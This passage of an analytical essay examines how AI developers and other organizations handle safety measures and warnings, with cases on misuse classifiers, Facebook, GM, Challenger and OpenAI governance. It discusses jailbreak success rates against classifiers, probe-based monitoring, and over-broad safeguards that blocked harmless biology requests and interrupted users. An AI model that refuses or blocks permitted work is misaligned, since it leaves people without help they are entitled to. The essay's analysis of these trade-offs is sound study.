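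By February 2025, Anthropic had a revised version that added 23.7% to computing costs. In a sample of 5,000 conversations, it raised the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points, or about 19 more refusals, too few to rule out chance. In automated tests, it cut the success rate of attacks from 86% to 4.4%.

Anthropic began using classifiers of this kind with Claude Opus 4 in May 2025. Its scaling policy required stronger safeguards once a model reached a set threshold for help with weapons, and Anthropic could not rule out that Opus 4 had reached it. The much cheaper version did not exist yet, so Anthropic accepted a substantial cost when it needed the classifiers to release its best model.

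The classifiers' added computation then fell quickly. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* reports that the new system adds roughly 1% to computation and refuses 0.05% of harmless requests. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei et al., 2026) compares the versions leading up to it.

| System | Computing cost (earlier system = 100) | Requests refused |
|---|---|---|
| Earlier system | 100 | 0.073% |
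| One classifier that reads both sides of the conversation | 150 | 0.038% |
| A small classifier that screens traffic for a larger one | 27.8 | 0.036% |
| A probe that screens traffic for a larger classifier | 3.5 | 0.050% |

Most of the saving came from using the larger, more expensive classifier less. In the final system, a probe passes only about 5.5% of traffic to that classifier. A probe is a very small program that reads the main model's internal activations, which are numbers the model already computes as it writes, so running one costs almost nothing.

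Anthropic reports an 87% drop in refusals, from the original 0.38% of requests to 0.05%. The drop is only about a third in the comparison by Cunningham and colleagues, where the earlier system refused 0.073%. The final system also refused slightly more than the two before it, though it used far less compute and was harder to defeat. The 0.05% comes from a shadow deployment in December 2025, in which the new system ran alongside the live one without affecting users, so it can't show how users would have reacted.

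### Annoyed users instead of a late launch

When Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, the model was good enough at biology and hacking to be dangerous, and the company did not yet have classifiers that could reliably separate harmful requests from similar harmless ones. So it used very broad classifiers, which sent most biology and chemistry questions to an older, weaker model. Anthropic said it wanted to release Fable 5 "both safely and quickly", and estimated that the safeguards would affect fewer than 5% of sessions.

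According to Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026), waiting for more precise classifiers would have delayed the general release by weeks or months. The company instead released the model with less precise ones and openly accepted that this would annoy some users. The trade-off is easy to defend because programmers got the new model immediately and biologists still had the old one. The decision also avoided giving competitors time in which they might have caught up.

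Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards*, writes that the safeguards' blocking of harmless requests became a running joke and that some users' sessions stopped in the middle of a task. Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026) cites Joseph Perla, founder of a company that routes requests to different AI models, who said his users wanted to rely less on Claude, partly because of these interventions. Perla's business benefits when customers split their requests among several models. Nobody has published a count of the users Anthropic lost.

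Anthropic responded within months. In August it rewrote the rules for its biology classifier and retrained it, and in testing the number of biology requests sent to a weaker model fell by about 85%. With Fable 5.1 in September, users of its coding tool could expect about 60% fewer interruptions from the cybersecurity safeguards. But Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1* attributes part of that reduction to a rule change that let the model help people find flaws in software, though not exploit them. In the trade-off model, a more precise classifier gives more usefulness for the same safety, whereas a looser rule may give up some safety to get it. Even after these changes, Anthropic said the Fable 5.1 classifiers were more likely to trigger than those on its Opus 5 model.

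At the June launch, Anthropic required 30 days' retention of all traffic on its strongest models, including traffic from business customers, so that it could detect attacks spread across many requests. This made other organizations' work harder. By September, Anthropic had worked with more than 100 customers to design a replacement that keeps the data on the customer's own cloud systems. The replacement was not ready, but Anthropic let eligible customers use Fable 5.1 with no retention in the meantime. Shlegeris had predicted the same outcome for measures that burden colleagues.

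Complaints can lead a developer to correct a safeguard only if people can see it. Willison (2026) quotes Anthropic's description of hidden safeguards in Fable 5 that would make the model less effective, without notice, for anyone using it to develop competing models. Anthropic estimated that these would affect about 0.03% of traffic. Users affected by mistake might conclude that the model was bad at the task, and Anthropic would hear much less about these errors than it did about biology.

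Safeguards also bring in money. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) explains that Fable's safeguards allow the company to offer it to everyone, while Mythos, the same model with fewer restrictions, is available only by application. In this respect, the classifiers resemble human feedback. They use computing power and reduce goodwill, but without them Anthropic would have had a much smaller market for its most expensive model.

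### Cheap probes and other people's work

Google DeepMind also uses probes on its Gemini models to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) write in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* that checking every conversation with a second language model could double the cost of running the first. Their best probes were about as accurate as a language model at less than one ten-thousandth of the cost. Sending the 8% of cases with the most uncertain probe scores to a language model reduced the error rate further, although the margins of error were wide.

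The optimising account explains well why developers did not adopt probes sooner despite such a large saving, even though researchers had described simple ones in 2016. The earlier probes were cheap but did not work well enough for a real product. Probes trained on short requests often failed on long ones, and training them on long ones cost over ten times as much. Kramár and colleagues designed probes that handle long requests without that training, and their findings informed the version that Google put into Gemini.

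When the researchers set the score at which a probe raises an alarm, they also gave the most weight to false alarms on ordinary requests, because they were more worried about annoying users than about missing attacks. This makes sense when nearly all requests to a product are harmless, but it means the prospect of losing users shaped the safeguard before any user had complained.

Rohin Shah is one of the paper's authors, and the project illustrates his side of the earlier argument. The paper's acknowledgements thank a separate group at Google that added the probes to Gemini. Running a probe takes almost no compute, but people outside the research team still had to build it into the product. Anthropic's classifiers needed similar work. *Constitutional Classifiers++* has 29 authors, 14 of whom contributed to the infrastructure for the probes and classifiers. An added computing cost of 1% doesn't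 include their time.

However, people at both companies did this work. Shah doubted that ten unpopular employees could get useful measures into place without making work for anyone. The researchers at Google and Anthropic presumably had a much better claim on their colleagues' time, because the safeguards supported published commitments to control the misuse of strong models.

### Facebook's lost visits

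Computing power and engineering work do not seem to have been the obstacle to a safety measure that Facebook tested in 2020. The company had asked users whether particular posts were good or bad for the world, and found that the most-viewed posts were more likely to be considered bad. Employees trained a system to predict which posts people would call "bad for the world" and to rank them lower in the news feed.

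The New York Times reported the results that November, using internal documents. The first version made these posts less visible, but it also reduced how often people opened Facebook, a measure called sessions that executives watched very closely. An internal summary described the results as good apart from the drop in sessions, which led the team to try something else. A second version demoted the posts less strongly, leaving more of them in people's feeds. Sessions did not fall, and Facebook approved it.

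Sessions seem to have had their own minimum, as in Simon's model of satisficing. A version that reduced sessions failed regardless of its other benefits, and the team adjusted the design until it passed. In the trade-off model, by contrast, leaders would accept fewer sessions for a large enough gain in safety. OpenAI's hesitation over its text watermark, which a survey suggested would drive users away, could fit either model.

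Facebook had accepted a drop in usage not long before the 2020 experiment, so the experiment doesn't show that the company would never accept one. In January 2018, Mark Zuckerberg announced that the company had begun showing fewer viral videos, and that its changes had cut the time people spent on Facebook by about 50 million hours a day, or roughly two minutes per daily user. He argued that the change would make the business stronger in the long run, so he may not have regarded it as a sacrifice. Still, it shows that Facebook's leaders could accept a drop in usage when the chief executive proposed it. The employees who ran the 2020 experiment, by contrast, had to find a version that didn't reduce visits.

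## When a safety decision is escalated, and why warnings stop on the way up

Many safety decisions, like Facebook's decision about lost visits, need to reach someone with enough authority to accept the downside. Escalation means passing a decision to a higher level of the organization. Companies escalate only a small share of their decisions, usually for good reasons, but the sorting that keeps trivial matters away from senior leaders can also stop serious warnings.

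### Why only exceptions go up

*Hierarchies and the Organization of Knowledge in Production* (Garicano, 2000) models a company whose employees face a stream of problems, some common and some rare. Learning to solve a type of problem takes time and effort, and asking for help takes up the time of the person asked, even if she can't answer. So it makes sense for workers to learn to solve the most common or easiest problems and pass the rest up to specialists, who solve the harder ones they know and pass up what remains.

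Suppose each employee gets 20 safety questions a week, and each question they escalate takes half an hour of a manager's 40-hour week. If employees can answer 90% of the questions themselves, each employee escalates two a week, and the manager can support 40 people. If they can answer only 80%, the manager can support 20, and if they escalate everything, the manager can support four.

*Knowledge-based Hierarchies* (Garicano and Rossi-Hansberg, 2014) reports that the first empirical studies had confirmed many of the theory's main implications. But the survey covers wages, productivity and trade, and contains little on safety warnings.

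The model also assumes that people know when they have failed to solve a problem. That is reasonable on a production line, where a machine that is still broken won't run, but a safety problem can look solved when it isn't. An engineer who wrongly decides that a fault is harmless believes she has dealt with it, so she sees no exception to escalate.

### Approving a launch and passing on a warning

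In *The Architecture of Economic Systems* (1986), Sah and Stiglitz compare two ways of combining the judgments of people who make mistakes. A project needs everyone's approval in a hierarchy, but only one person's in what they call a polyarchy. Their earlier *Human Fallibility and Economic Organization* (1985) shows that if two independent reviewers each approve a project with probability p, a hierarchy approves it with probability p² and a polyarchy with probability p(2 − p).

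Suppose each reviewer approves a dangerous launch with probability 0.3 and a safe one with probability 0.8.

| Rule | Dangerous launches approved | Safe launches approved |
|---|---|---|
| One reviewer decides | 30% | 80% |
| Both must approve | 9% | 64% |
| Either can approve | 51% | 96% |

Requiring both approvals stops most dangerous launches but also blocks 36% of safe ones. If ten in every 100 launches are dangerous, requiring both approvals instead of either one prevents about four more dangerous launches and blocks about 29 more safe ones. The stricter rule is then better if a dangerous launch does more than about seven times as much harm as a safe one does good. A developer might reasonably require one approval for a change to the chatbot's tone and both for a model that could help someone make a weapon.

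These figures depend on the reviewers being independent. If the second reviewer trusts the first without checking, the company still approves 30% of dangerous launches. Adding a second reviewer may even make things worse, because the first may be less careful if she expects someone else to catch her mistakes.

Layers of approval that can stop an unsafe launch can also stop a warning, because each manager on its way up has to approve it. If four managers each pass on a warning with probability 0.8, it reaches the top with probability 0.8⁴, or 41%. A company can therefore lose most of its warnings even if every manager is fairly conscientious. Raising each manager's probability to 0.95 would get 81% of warnings to the top. Leaving it at 0.8 but adding a direct line to the top that works 80% of the time would get 88% through, if the line were independent of the managers. So a company that adds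 layers of approval to make its launches safer should also give warnings a way around those layers.

### How doubt gets lost

A warning can also reach the top in a form that no longer worries anyone. March and Simon called this uncertainty absorption in *Organizations* (1958). People pass on the conclusions they drew from the evidence but not the evidence itself, so the next level can't tell how doubtful those conclusions were.

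Suppose a tester gets dangerous answers from a model in three of 20 attempts. The true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 3% to 38%. Her manager reports "some failures, under investigation", and the launch summary lists "no confirmed blocking issues". Each statement is a defensible summary of the one before, but an executive who reads the last one has no reason to ask for more tests. OpenAI's GPT-4o testers had a different problem, because the warning that reached the people deciding on the launch was little more than a feeling.

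Executives have to rely on summaries, because reading all the evidence would mean doing everyone else's job. Summaries are safest when the executive can recognize an odd one and knows whom to ask about it. The danger is greatest when the person summarizing would prefer a particular answer. Kroll and colleagues describe a stress test at Silicon Valley Bank that showed how badly rising interest rates would hurt the bank. The risk department responded by changing a core assumption in its model. About two and a half years later, losses tied to rising rates set off the run that destroyed the bank.

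Classification has a similar effect. Companies sort issues into categories and attach rules to each one, such as who must review it and whether cost matters. If someone files an issue under the wrong category, the rule that would have sent it to senior managers never applies.

### The GM ignition switch

General Motors took about ten years to recall cars whose ignition switch could slip out of the "run" position while the car was moving. When it did, the engine stalled, the driver lost power steering and power brakes, and the airbags would not deploy. GM's compensation fund later accepted claims for 124 deaths.

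GM hired the lawyer Anton Valukas to find out why the recall had taken so long. His team interviewed more than 230 witnesses and collected over 41 million documents. Valukas told the Senate that GM's engineers knew about the stalls from the start but did not consider them a safety issue (*Testimony of Anton R. Valukas*, 2014). They reasoned that a driver could still wrestle a stalled car to the side of the road (MPR News, *Engineer's 'switch from hell' began GM recall woes*, 2014). The engineers investigating the Chevrolet Cobalt in 2004 and 2005 did not realize that the airbags in a stalled car would also be off.

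GM staff therefore treated the fault as a matter of "customer convenience", in the words of the Valukas report (quoted in GM Authority, 2014). Several committees debated whether any of the possible fixes was cost-effective, as is normal for a problem of convenience. The report found that cost would have been immaterial if GM had categorized the problem properly. A February 2005 notice to dealers mentioned the potential for a "stall", according to an extract posted by the Center for Auto Safety (2016). So people in the company were sharing the facts, but the way GM had categorized the fault made them look minor.

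GM's lawyers needed the general counsel's approval only for settlements above about $5 million. A series of smaller settlements over the same fault could therefore be approved without reaching him, even though the series was the most important sign that something was wrong. ACC Docket, a magazine for corporate lawyers, adds that junior lawyers tend to rely on the normal chain of command unless they are nearly certain that a problem exists. Few junior lawyers at GM could have been that certain, because the engineers had not explained the fault.

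Critics doubt that the label was an honest mistake. The Center for Auto Safety's *CAS Statement on GM Release of Valukas Report* points out that there had already been more than 300 safety recalls for stalling, and that GM had lost an important court case over whether stalling was a safety defect. CNNMoney's *GM deleted references to engines stalling* (2014) reports that GM employees avoided words that might attract regulators' attention. An early draft of a December 2005 service bulletin used the word "stall", but the version GM sent to dealers and the regulator did not.

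This evidence makes it hard to believe that everyone at GM innocently misunderstood what a stall was. But both explanations can be true, because employees who learn to avoid the word "stall" make it harder for colleagues to recognize a danger they would have acted on. The engineers also seem not to have known about the airbag problem, since otherwise they would have had little reason to spend months debating the price of a fix.

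The later delays are harder to blame on how GM labeled the problem. Outsiders had connected the switch to the airbag failures by 2007. By 2011, GM knew there was a pattern and that the switch might be responsible, and its outside lawyers had warned that it might face punitive damages for waiting so long. The investigation still made little progress. An engineer caused part of the delay by changing the switch in 2006 without changing its part number, then telling investigators he had never changed it. In 2013, an expert working for a plaintiff's lawyer took switches apart and found the difference, but GM took another ten months to begin the recall. By then GM had categorized the problem correctly and had good evidence, but nobody with enough authority was treating it as urgent.

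The optimising account explains the early debate over cost reasonably well, given what the engineers believed, but not why nobody checked that belief against the information in GM's own databases.

### The Challenger launch decision

At GM, the warning stayed in committees for years. The night before the space shuttle Challenger's fatal launch, engineers warned NASA managers directly, but their warning still did not reach the officials in charge.

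Rubber O-rings sealed the joints between segments of the space shuttle Challenger's booster rockets. On January 27, 1986, engineers at Morton Thiokol, which made the boosters, advised NASA not to launch below 53°F, the temperature of the coldest previous flight, because they feared that cold rubber would seal too slowly. The forecast for the next morning was far colder. Managers at NASA's Marshall Space Flight Center challenged the engineers' data, and Thiokol asked for a break to discuss it privately. One senior Thiokol executive told the head of engineering to take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat. Four managers then approved the launch over the engineers' objections. The shuttle broke apart 73 seconds into the flight, killing all seven people on board.

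The Rogers Commission, which investigated the accident for President Reagan, found that the officials responsible for the final launch decision did not know about Thiokol's initial advice or its engineers' continued opposition. Marshall's managers regarded the O-rings as their own responsibility and considered the question settled once Thiokol changed its recommendation. They had the contractor's approval to report, and the reporting rules did not require them to tell their superiors about the disagreement behind it, although that was the most useful information they had.

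The engineers had also struggled to present their evidence. They concentrated on flights with damaged O-rings, one of which had taken place in warm weather, so temperature did not seem to matter much. The commission also looked at flights without damage and found that three of the 20 flights at 66°F or above had O-ring damage, compared with all four at 63°F or below. That comparison might have been harder to argue with than the engineers' professional judgment.

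However, Marshall and Thiokol had briefed senior NASA officials at headquarters on the O-rings in August 1985. The commission thought that briefing was detailed enough to require a fix before the next flight. But Marshall and Thiokol had also concluded that it was safe to continue flying, and the officials accepted this conclusion along with the evidence.

In *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), the sociologist Diane Vaughan explained why so many careful people accepted damage to the shuttle's O-rings. She called the process the normalization of deviance. The original design did not allow for any O-ring damage. When engineers found some on an early flight, they studied it and decided that the remaining margin was sufficient. The next flights came back safely, so engineers came to expect damage within certain limits, and they widened those limits after finding worse damage. Each step followed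 NASA's procedures. In July 1985, the Marshall manager in charge of the boosters formally restricted launches because of the O-rings, then waived the restriction for every flight that followed, including Challenger's last.

The Rogers Commission and Vaughan disagree about what escalation would have achieved. The commission thought the top officials would probably have postponed the launch if they had known all the facts. Vaughan's account makes this less certain, because those officials had accepted the same damage for years. If the warning had reached them as a summary of a settled technical argument, they might well have accepted the damage again. But a written recommendation from the manufacturer not to launch was unusual and would have been much harder to treat as routine.

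Kroll and colleagues conclude from the Thiokol case that a culture that permits dissent is necessary but not enough, because dissenters also need protected channels and a real ability to affect decisions. They think it matters most whether an organization has agreed beforehand to treat a concern as decisive. Thiokol's engineers were allowed to object, but their managers could reopen the question until they got a different answer.

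### Rules that sent decisions to the top

Some AI developers have made this kind of agreement in advance. In 2025, Anthropic's scaling policy required a level of safeguards called ASL-3 for any model that could substantially help people with basic technical training make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer had to approve the company's conclusion about each new model.

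Anthropic first applied ASL-3 in May 2025, when it released Claude Opus 4. In one of its trials, people who used the model to plan how to acquire a biological weapon scored 63%, compared with 25% for people who had only the internet. The result did not prove that Opus 4 had crossed the threshold, but under the policy, doubt was a reason to use the stronger safeguards. Thiokol's engineers had been in the opposite position, because their managers had in effect asked them to prove that a launch would be dangerous. The rule also left less room for uncertainty absorption, because an inconclusive answer also required action.

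The case is imperfect evidence for fixed rules because Anthropic revised its policy eight days before the release, so that ASL-3 security no longer had to protect against some sophisticated insiders. Anthropic may have had a good reason, since stopping a determined employee is very difficult. But a company that can change a requirement just before it applies is less constrained than its written policy suggests.

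In April 2026, Anthropic restricted access to Claude Mythos Preview, a model that was unusually good at finding and exploiting software flaws. The blogger thezvi wrote in *OpenAI #16* that Anthropic worked with leading security companies to patch thousands of previously unknown flaws the model had found. Anthropic explained in the model's system card that its scaling policy did not require the restriction. The company's leaders made the decision without a formal threshold.

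They could do so because the evidence was unusually vivid. A list of working attacks on widely used software needs little interpretation and loses much less of its meaning in a summary than a test score does. The restriction also benefited Anthropic by attracting publicity and giving large customers access to the model. A developer may be slower to restrict a model when the dangers are ambiguous and the restriction brings no such benefits.

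Microsoft's rule for "sensitive uses" applies to products rather than model capabilities. Employees must report a planned use of AI to the company's Office of Responsible AI if the use could affect someone's legal position or life opportunities, cause physical or psychological injury, or threaten human rights. Specialists then advise the product team and can escalate difficult cases.

Microsoft's 2024 transparency report counted more than 900 submissions since 2019, about 300 of them in 2023. Nearly 70% of the 2023 cases involved generative AI. So employees do use the process, and its triggers were broad enough to cover generative AI, which had barely reached the market when Microsoft wrote them. The triggers are also based on possible consequences, which a product manager can often recognize without understanding how the model works. A similar rule would have helped at GM, because employees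 could have escalated any fault that shut off a moving car's engine without knowing about the airbags.

However, the count doesn't show how many sensitive projects employees failed to report, or how often a review changed anything. A rising number could mean that staff had become more careful, but Microsoft was also building far more AI products in 2023. An audit of a random sample of unreported projects would be a much better test of whether the triggers work.

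### The GPT-4 test in India

Microsoft and OpenAI also set up a joint Deployment Safety Board, whose processes date from 2021. Microsoft's *2023 UK AI Safety Summit Response* (2023) explains that the two developers had defined capability thresholds that would trigger a review before a model's first release.

By the time of that statement, Microsoft had already bypassed the board at least once. In 2022, it tested GPT-4 on users in India through Bing before the board had approved the test, and against OpenAI's advice. Madhyamam's *India was first GPT-4 test market without users knowing, report claims* summarizes the New Yorker investigation by Ronan Farrow and Andrew Marantz that found this.

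In the passage that thezvi quotes, Farrow and Marantz write that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, spent many hours briefing the board without mentioning the test. One director, Tasha McCauley, heard of it when an employee took her aside after a meeting and asked if she knew about "the breach" in India. Jacob Hilton, then a researcher at OpenAI, recalled, "It just was kind of completely ignored."

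According to a summary of Keach Hagey's book in *The Fall and Rise of Sam Altman*, Altman told the directors that winter that the joint board had approved three somewhat controversial enhancements to GPT-4. Another director, Helen Toner, later learned that it had approved only one. Directors who were told the enhancements had been approved had no reason to ask for the underlying documents.

Unlike in the GM and NASA failures, nobody here seems to have doubted that the test needed a review. The joint board was weak because one of its two members could deploy a model without the board's consent. No rule appears to have required anyone to tell OpenAI's directors when that happened, and they learned of it through an employee's private question.

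### The dispute over GPT-4 Turbo

A year later, people at OpenAI disagreed about whether GPT-4 Turbo, a faster and cheaper version of GPT-4, needed the joint board's review. Much of what is publicly known comes from Elon Musk's lawsuit against Altman and OpenAI, in which several of those people testified under oath.

Mira Murati, OpenAI's former chief technology officer, testified that Altman had told her the legal team had cleared a new model to skip the board. Asked whether she believed he was telling the truth, she said no (Harrison Dupré, 2026, *Under Threat of Perjury, OpenAI's Former CTO Is Admitting Some Very Interesting Stuff*). She said she checked with Jason Kwon, a senior OpenAI lawyer, found that his view did not match what Altman had told her, and sent the model to the board to be safe.

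OpenAI's chief scientist, Ilya Sutskever, included the dispute in a 52-page memo he sent to three independent directors in the fall of 2023, shortly before he joined them in removing Altman. In *Videotaped Deposition of Ilya Sutskever*, he testified that all the screenshots in that part of the memo came from Murati. He had not spoken to Kwon, and he did not know whether GPT-4 Turbo had gone through the board. At the time he thought he knew Altman's position on the review, but he later realized he knew it only second-hand.

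| Person | Account of GPT-4 Turbo's review | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Murati | Altman wrongly said lawyers had cleared the model to skip it; she had the model reviewed | Her own conversations |
| Sutskever | Altman misrepresented Kwon's opinion; does not know if the review took place | Murati's screenshots and account |
| Musk's lawyer | Altman released the model without a review | A claim he intended to prove at trial |

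The lawyer's version, which Piedmont Exedra reported during the trial, conflicts with Murati's. Hers is probably the most reliable of the three accounts because she took part in the events and testified under oath, though she now runs a competitor. KTVU's *Live updates* (2026) reports that the jury sided with Altman and OpenAI, but the trial was mainly about whether they had betrayed the company's nonprofit purpose, so the verdict does not settle what Altman told Murati.

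Sutskever's memo is a good example of uncertainty absorption, even though he was trying to give the directors more information. Kwon's view reached them through Murati and then Sutskever, who stated it with more confidence than he could later defend. He had suggested that the directors interview several people about other parts of the memo, but he did not know whether anyone had. He has since said that second-hand knowledge is an invitation for further investigation.

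He did not send the memo to Altman, because he thought Altman would find a way to make the discussions disappear, and he used a disappearing email because he feared a leak. He had considered replacing Altman for at least a year, so the memo was more than a safety warning. Still, the ordinary chain of command can't deal with a complaint about the person at the top. People have to go around that person, and the secrecy this requires makes it harder to check the facts.

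Murati's handling of the review worked better. She noticed a claim she could verify, asked the person it was attributed to, and chose the safer option when the two accounts differed. This took one conversation, and she did not have to prove that anyone had lied.

### Can a company escalate everything?

After failures like these, telling staff to report every concern to senior leaders would not work for long because, as in Garicano's model, leaders' time is limited. If a panel of executives has ten hours a week for safety and each issue needs half an hour, it can deal properly with 20. If staff send it 200, it has three minutes for each.

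Layers of management also remove false alarms. Suppose employees raise 1,000 warnings a year, of which ten are serious and the rest are mistaken. Suppose also that each manager has an 80% chance of passing on a serious warning and a 30% chance of passing on a mistaken one.

| Levels of management | Serious warnings that reach the top | False alarms that reach the top |
|---|---|---|
| One | 8 | 297 |
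| Four | About 4 | About 8 |

With four levels, senior leaders receive about 12 warnings, a third of them serious. With one level, they receive about 305, fewer than 3% of them serious. Leaders who find that nearly every warning is mistaken will probably start to ignore them. Something similar happens in hospitals. *Overriding of Drug Safety Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry* (van der Sijs et al., 2006) reviewed studies in which doctors overrode between 49% and 96% of the safety alerts they saw when prescribing drugs.

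So the overload argument is right that a company shouldn't escalate everything. Sah and Stiglitz (1988), in *Committees, Hierarchies and Polyarchies*, analyze how the ideal amount of review balances the gains from more evaluation against its costs. This approach works well for decisions that come up often enough for a company to learn its error rates. A developer can estimate how often its reviewers misjudge ordinary product changes, but it has almost no data on how often they would miss a catastrophe.

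The argument is a weaker defense of what happened in the cases above. NASA's top officials were not flooded with written recommendations from contractors against launching, and OpenAI's directors did not have so many unauthorized tests to discuss that Altman needed to omit one. GM arguably had too much review of the wrong kind, since Valukas criticized its "byzantine committee structures". In these organizations, a few more well-chosen escalations would have taken very little of their leaders' time.

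A company can also reduce the load on leaders by attaching a default action to a warning, so that people are protected without waiting for someone senior to respond. For example, OpenAI's rule after the Hugging Face breach is that staff respond to a severe alert by pausing the activity, unless they can quickly confirm that the alert is false. Leaders then only have to decide whether to restart it.

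### Which triggers the cases support

Thresholds have the best record at AI developers, but how well they work depends on what triggers them. Anthropic's threshold worked in May 2025 because it concerned the danger itself and took effect if the company couldn't rule that danger out. GM's limit on settlements was also a threshold, but it applied to the size of individual payments, when the sign of danger was the pattern across payments. A threshold also can't cover a risk nobody has thought of, as the decision about Mythos Preview shows.

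The evidence for naming a responsible officer is more mixed. Anthropic's rule required specific people to approve a conclusion, which makes it hard for any of them to assume that someone else has dealt with it. Valukas found that assumption throughout GM, where employees described a "GM salute", which meant crossing one's arms and pointing at other people. But NASA also had a named manager for the boosters, and he waived his own restriction flight after flight. A named officer probably helps most when someone else, preferably someone not responsible for the schedule, has to approve any exception.

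Publicity and outside pressure move problems upward, but usually after people have been hurt. GM's staff did not understand that the switch had changed until a plaintiff's expert took it apart. Publicity is also a poor guide to how serious a risk is, and a company can delay it for years by settling cases quietly.

Disagreement may be the most neglected trigger for escalation. A rule that any unresolved technical objection must go one level up, in the objector's own words, would have taken the Thiokol engineers' concerns to the officials responsible for the launch. It would also have limited uncertainty absorption, because a manager could have added a reply but not replaced the objection with a summary. At OpenAI, conflicting accounts of what the company's lawyers had said were enough for Murati to choose a review. NASA now has a formal process for staff to take a dissent to a higher authority.

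The rule should not overload anyone if people settle most disagreements before having to escalate them, though a company would need to count them to be sure. Appointing an official critic is a poor substitute. Kroll and colleagues cite experiments in which a devil's advocate had little effect when the dissent was not authentic.

A disagreement rule also depends on people being willing to disagree openly. In October 2026, OpenAI defended firing several safety researchers over what it called a breach of trust, while the researchers said the firings would make other safety staff afraid to raise concerns (CBS News' *OpenAI defends firing AI safety researchers* (2026)). OpenAI may have had good grounds that outsiders can't judge. But an employee deciding whether to object will think about what happened to colleagues who did. In the earlier arithmetic, if fear halves the chance that anyone raises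 a warning, about 20% of warnings will get through four levels of management instead of 41%, and only half would reach the top even through a perfect direct line.

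## What happens to a practice after it is adopted

A rule that sends unresolved objections to senior managers protects nobody if staff stop using it after six months. After a company adopts a practice, people may use it as its designers intended, or they may complete the formal steps but do little of the work behind them. The company may also revise the practice openly or drop it. Outsiders can easily confuse these outcomes because companies seldom announce that they have stopped doing something.

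### Practices that exist mainly on paper

Organizations often adopt a structure because other people expect them to have it. Meyer and Rowan (1977) argued in *Institutionalized Organizations* that meeting these expectations gives an organization legitimacy and resources and makes it more likely to survive, whether or not the structure helps with the work. A developer without a safety policy looks irresponsible to regulators and customers, even if none of them knows how well such policies work.

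The expected structure may fit badly with the work staff do, or conflict with something else outsiders expect, such as fast releases. Meyer and Rowan thought organizations cope by decoupling, which means keeping the structure while letting the work go on much as before. Such organizations also avoid inspecting results too closely, since that would expose the gap between the structure and the work. A hospital, for example, may be more comfortable counting how many patients it treats than how many it cures.

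Decoupling is easier to recognize from the money, time and authority a practice receives than from the policy's wording. Suppose a developer announces that specialists will try to break every model before launch. If it employs two of them, gives them the model three days before release and sends their report to someone who can't delay the launch, the practice exists mainly in the announcement. Some practices are cheap, so a small budget suggests decoupling only when it is well below what the work requires.

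A safety practice can become an empty structure without anyone being cynical. The executive who announced the testing may believe it is going well, and the two specialists may be working hard. An empty structure can also be useful later, because after an incident, someone who already has the title of safety officer is in a better position to ask for staff than someone who must first argue that the job should exist.

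### The capability trap

A practice can also decay when everyone involved sincerely wants it to work. Repenning and Sterman (2001), in *Nobody Ever Gets Credit for Fixing Problems that Never Happened*, explain how, using what they call the capability trap. In a factory it works like this:

1. Managers demand more output.
2. Workers find the time by skipping maintenance and training.
3. Output rises at once, because machines that should be shut for servicing are still running.
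4. Months later the neglected machines break down more often, and output falls.
5. Managers respond to the fall by demanding more output.

The delay between the third and fourth steps makes the trap hard to see. In an invented example, a safety team has 100 hours a week and normally spends 80 running tests and 20 maintaining its tools. It completes 80 tests a week. Under pressure, it spends all 100 hours on testing, and its tools then lose 10% of their effectiveness each month.

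| Month | Tests per week without maintenance | Tests per week with maintenance |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 80 |
| 2 | 90 | 80 |
| 3 | 81 | 80 |
| 4 | 73 | 80 |
| 5 | 66 | 80 |
| 6 | 59 | 80 |

Weekly output doesn't fall below the old level until the fourth month, and the team's total stays ahead until the sixth. A manager who reviewed the change after one quarter would call it a success. Reversing the change is also hard. If the team goes back to 20 hours of maintenance in month six, output immediately drops from 59 tests to 47 and recovers only as the tools improve.

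Managers can also draw the wrong lesson. In *Capability Traps and Self-Confirming Attribution Errors in the Dynamics of Process Improvement*, Repenning and Sterman studied one firm's attempt to improve two core processes and found that success depended on how managers' explanations for poor performance interacted with the delay before improvement work paid off. A manager who thinks people are slacking applies pressure, sees output jump and concludes that slacking was the problem.

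The idea has spread well beyond factories. *The Capability Trap*, a conference paper, suggests that it helps explain the collapse of a highway bridge in Minneapolis and problems in American health care. An explanation applied this broadly needs evidence in each case that things got better before they failed, since many failures don't follow that pattern.

Anthropic may have fallen into a mild form of this trap. Its original scaling policy required tests for dangerous abilities every three months. In a 2024 review, Anthropic (2026) admitted that its latest round had finished three days late and that some tests had left out basic techniques for bringing out a model's full ability. It extended the interval to six months to avoid rushed work. Accepting fewer tests in return for better ones is the standard way out of the trap. But the longer interval also lets a model go longer between tests,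 and it relaxed a deadline the company had just missed.

### Surgical checklists

The World Health Organization's surgical checklist is the best-measured example of a practice that spread quickly and then seemed to lose its effect. Its 19 items include confirming the patient's identity and counting the instruments afterward. *A surgical safety checklist to reduce morbidity and mortality* (2009) reports a test of the checklist in eight hospitals, in cities including Seattle, London and Ifakara, Tanzania. Complications fell by about a third and deaths by nearly half, according to WHO's *Checklist helps reduce surgical complications, deaths*.

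Ontario then told its hospitals to adopt checklists. In *Introduction of surgical safety checklists in Ontario, Canada* (2014), David Urbach and colleagues asked every acute care hospital in the province when it had started using one, then used health records to compare patient outcomes in the three months before and after. Fierce Healthcare reported the results under the headline *surgical safety checklists may not improve patient outcomes after all*.

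| | Eight-hospital study | Ontario study |
|---|---|---|
| Hospitals | 8, in eight countries' health systems | 101, in one province |
| Before the checklist | 3,733 patients | 109,341 operations |
| After the checklist | 3,955 patients | 106,370 operations |
| Deaths | 1.5% to 0.8% | 0.71% to 0.65% |
| Complications | 11% to 7% | 3.86% to 3.82% |

Neither change in Ontario was statistically significant. The study was about 28 times as large as the first, so it would easily have detected a halving of deaths. It could have missed a smaller benefit, since its margin of error allowed for a fall of up to about 20% in the odds of dying.

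One explanation, which the Harvard patient safety expert Lucian Leape gave in an editorial published with the study, is that many Ontario hospitals filled in the checklist without really using it. The Hospitalist's *Self-reported ‘100%’ compliance unlikely* reports his doubts about hospitals that claimed perfect compliance. It is much easier for a hospital to order surgeons to tick 19 boxes than to get a nurse to interrupt a surgeon. Newsday raises the possibility that the mandate itself was part of the problem.

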